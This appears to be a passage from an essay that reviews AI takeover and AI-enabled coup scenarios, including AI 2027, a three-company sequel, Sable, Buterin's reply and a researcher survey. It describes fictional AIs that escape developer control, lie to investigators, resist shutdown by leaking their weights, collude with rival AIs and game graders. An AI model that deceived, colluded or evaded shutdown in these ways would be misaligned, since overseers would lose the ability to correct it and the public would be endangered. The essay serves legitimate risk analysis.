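Delegation could also help some people seize power from others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, might do this with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and designing weapons. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

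Even dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. A developer might also build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the most powerful capabilities for a few insiders. None of these cases requires an AI system to disobey the person it works for.

Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to hide. If a coup needs 1,000 human participants, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, somebody almost certainly will. If five people can carry out the same plot with AI systems that never report anyone, the chance of exposure falls to about 5%. AI systems that refused illegal orders and reported them to several independent authorities could restore some of the lost protection. But the silence of OpenAI's agents in July shows that developers can't assume their systems will report wrongdoing.

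For citizens, a coup of this kind could be a decisive moment even if every AI system was perfectly obedient. It could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would already have got rid of the soldiers and officials who might have helped them take power back.

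## Scenarios, surveys and forecasts

Anyone who writes a detailed scenario has to work out how jumps in capability, rival AI systems and delegation would affect one another. Several groups have written such scenarios. The groups disagree about whether there would be a decisive moment, and each scenario includes an assumption that creates or prevents one.

### Sable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI system Sable gets a copy of itself out of its developer's control after its overnight run. It still needs people, so it steals money and finds humans to work for it. Later it releases an engineered virus that causes cancer, and people give AI more and more computing power and responsibility because they are desperate for treatments.

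Sable's escape isn't yet a takeover, because people could probably have defeated the escaped copy in its first weeks if they had known about it. The decisive opportunity depends on one system gaining abilities overnight that its developer can't see, while nobody else has a system good enough to find it. If a rival company's AI had spotted the copy early and people had acted on the report, the story might have ended in a serious incident rather than a takeover.

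### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. In September 2027, its researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a different ending for each result.

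In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. By December 2027 Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps being helpful and gaining influence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that this was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The attack comes about two and a half years later, in mid-2030.

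Meanwhile, the American and Chinese AI systems make a deal. They have different goals, but neither wants to fight the other. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AI with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. The two governments believe it will serve both peoples, but it actually serves the two AI systems that designed it. From then on, no rival AI is left to resist a takeover. Consensus-1 still waits, because it wants to be very sure of winning and grows stronger every month. Most people see each quiet week as more evidence that it is safe.

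This ending therefore has a decisive opportunity, but nobody notices when it arrives. That opportunity depends on people giving Agent-5 power and on AI research becoming extremely fast. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has done the equivalent of a century of thinking in six months. At that rate, a three-month lead over a rival amounts to 50 years of thinking.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. When researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work, the copies tell contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so people can follow its thoughts. That model helps build stronger ones, up to a superintelligence called Safer-4.

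DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, and it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 and its American masters will get most of the resources in space, while DeepCent's AI will get the rest and won't object if they overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the deal, and the Chinese leaders hear only about a peace treaty.

The slowdown removes Agent-4's opportunity because people cut off its communications in time and learn to read its successors' reasoning. OpenBrain still faces the untested step that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. When it builds Safer-4, its alignment team knows that it has only one chance to get this right and couldn't detect a mistake until too late, though the team succeeds in this ending.

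### Three companies instead of one

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores what might happen if OpenBrain, the leading company in the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, had two American competitors only a month behind. Several companies were close together at the start of 2026, so the real race was more even than the one in *AI 2027*. The new scenario also lets the AI Agent-4 resist being shut down. Kokotajlo admits that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

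In the new version, Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. It allies with the leading Chinese AI, then publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen start using it. Agent-4 and its ally gain access to weapons in several countries, but estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%.

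The two misaligned systems could wait for better odds, but Elara-3, an aligned American model, has far more computing power and will soon surpass them. They therefore threaten war and offer a settlement that gives them 75% of the resources in space and gives Elara-3 the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

In this scenario, the misaligned systems get most of what they want without ever having a decisive opportunity for takeover. If they value resources in proportion to their share and expect nothing from a failed attack, a secure 75% of resources is better for them than any attempt with less than a 75% chance of success. People accept this division to avoid a terrible war and a 10% chance of losing everything. Deterrence prevents a takeover, but people still give up most of the resources.

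The scenario's key assumption is that one of the strongest AI systems is aligned. Its main writer, Steven, thinks this becomes more likely when there are more companies, but he says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of aligning their AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 49%, though the benefit of having more companies would shrink if they all used similar methods. Closer competition might also lower each company's chance, since none would want to slow down for safety.

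### Buterin's reply: defenders would have advanced AI too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that in AI 2027's race ending the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He points out that even in this ending people can cure cancer and perhaps ageing by 2029. He thinks that if the best AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to install air filters and virus detectors in buildings.

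He applies this first to the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the race ending. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and even a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so the measures would reduce that number to less than one and the disease would die out.

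Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage in computer security as well, once developers can use AI to find nearly every flaw before they release a program. People could resist manipulation with the help of AI assistants that run on their users' own devices and act in those users' interests. An AI that already holds a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part, though Buterin doesn't claim that humans would easily win a war against a superintelligence.

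Buterin's argument holds only if local authorities control physical security without being puppets of the leading AI, and if that AI can neither disable everyone's defences at once nor convince people that they don't need any. He thinks people can influence all of these conditions, so he objects to treating a takeover by the leading AI as inevitable. He also thinks it is dangerous to build a single dominant AI and hope that it is aligned, because nobody could resist it if it wasn't.

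Kokotajlo (2025) partly agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He expects a real conflict to be messier than the one he wrote, and thinks defenders would have a better chance if AI took longer to develop. His main reply is that the race ending contains no loyal AI that could build these defences in time. The misaligned systems have used their lead to drive out or absorb competitors, so people are asking those same systems for protection. The systems could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

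Kokotajlo also fears that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of it during the fastest period of progress. But at least one of their systems would have to be aligned, and he expects the extra safety work to delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson was less worried about a six-month lag, since factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. He also suggested a way to catch an AI that withholds good defences. OpenBrain could ask the AI and a group of human experts for separate lists of the 50 most promising projects. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and OpenBrain could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that employees would probably disagree about whether the AI was evil or had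 just made a reasonable choice they didn't like. But he accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted these defences.

In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter imagined one of them helping people defeat the others in return for 80% of the universe's resources. A third commenter replied that people couldn't enforce that deal, because the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them.

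I think Buterin is right that the original scenario makes the final attack look too easy. Kokotajlo's reply is stronger on whether the defences would exist, since many AI systems don't help if the trustworthy ones are too weak or arrive too late. They mostly disagree about how far apart the leading companies will be and whether at least one will have an aligned system in time.

### Slower and more widely shared AI

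*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. It sorts them by speed and centralization. AI either automates research and improves rapidly or levels off into narrower tools, and either one actor dominates development or several compete.

In the Plateau scenario, AI companies run short of good training data, and their agents learn to trick automatic graders instead of mastering tasks. In its first ending, a huge final training run gives disappointing results, investors leave, and people gradually learn to use cheap AI with modest abilities. This ending has no decisive moment because no AI system becomes capable of taking over.

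In the second ending, the training run succeeds. Four months later a competitor releases the weights of an equally good model, and outsiders remove its safeguards. Criminals then attack shops, transport companies and local governments, until better defences and constant vigilance restore some stability. The danger here comes from many people misusing AI, none of whom can win outright.

CFG's Big AI scenario describes a third possibility, in which a few companies control AI agents that become very capable but still need human oversight. In one ending, called "silicon blackmail", not even governments can challenge these companies. That could be a decisive moment for everyone else, but people would have seized the advantage, with their AI systems only helping them.

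The Plateau scenario already looks doubtful. In it, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but the best score on Epoch's index was still rising steadily that September. Progress could still slow later. CFG chose its scenarios partly to help governments test their policies against very different futures, so a scenario can be useful even if its dates are wrong.

A slower transition could also be deliberate. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under the plan, and the plan's co-author Thomas Larsen wants this to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

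The agreement is meant to keep any one system from getting far ahead and to give people time to correct mistakes. People would also have more time to decide what to delegate to AI, but they would still delegate a great deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the share of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s at only 8%.

### How much a scenario can show

A good scenario shows that a series of events fits together, and it can expose gaps in a plan. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, expecting him to have trouble explaining who would build the defensive tools before OpenBrain's AI could undermine them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tested their own ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments.

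None of this shows how likely a scenario is. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. But takeover could also happen in many ways that nobody has written down, so the low probability of one detailed scenario is only weak evidence that takeover is unlikely.

Scenarios that reach similar endings may not be independent evidence. Steven tried two other endings before he returned to a treaty that Consensus-1 enforces. He was surprised by how closely this matched the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Because he had taken Consensus-1 from that scenario, he didn't know whether he had found something interesting about the world or just lacked imagination.

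The date superhuman AI arrives matters less here than how far ahead the leader is. AI 2027 used what was then considered the most likely year for superhuman AI, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project thinks the version with three companies could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035 if AI research speeds up as sharply. A later date would still give people more time to build the defences Buterin wants.

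### What researchers believe about the path to catastrophe

In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they considered most likely, and 75 replied. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, and estimated the chance that it had happened in each of several ways.

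The survey's options included a single superintelligence that quickly takes over, as in Bostrom's book, and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (the slow loss of control and the AI systems that seek influence). Respondents could also choose war, deliberate misuse or something else. They disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

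The survey is useful because it separated sudden takeover from gradual loss of control, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers answered in 2020, before ChatGPT and long before groups of AI agents attacked a real company. They also came from a small field in which many people had read the same few books and essays. Another 60 researchers were contacted but didn't reply.

There seems to be no comparable survey from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether experts now consider a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of control more likely. A new survey would be more useful if it also covered whether one AI system or several would be involved, and whether people would recognize the point of no return when it came.

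We can't answer these questions from estimates of total risk, because those estimates don't separate the different ways disaster could happen. MacAskill has put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts, while Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Two people could both put the risk at 10%, with one assigning 9 percentage points to a sudden takeover and 1 to a gradual loss of control, and the other doing the reverse. The first would probably care most about stopping any system from getting far ahead, and the second about making sure people can still do without AI.

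Davidson's guess about people losing power despite aligned AI is more relevant because it compares that path with coups and misaligned AI, but it is one person's judgement. Even if hundreds of experts agreed with him, we would know more about expert opinion but still would not have measured the risk.
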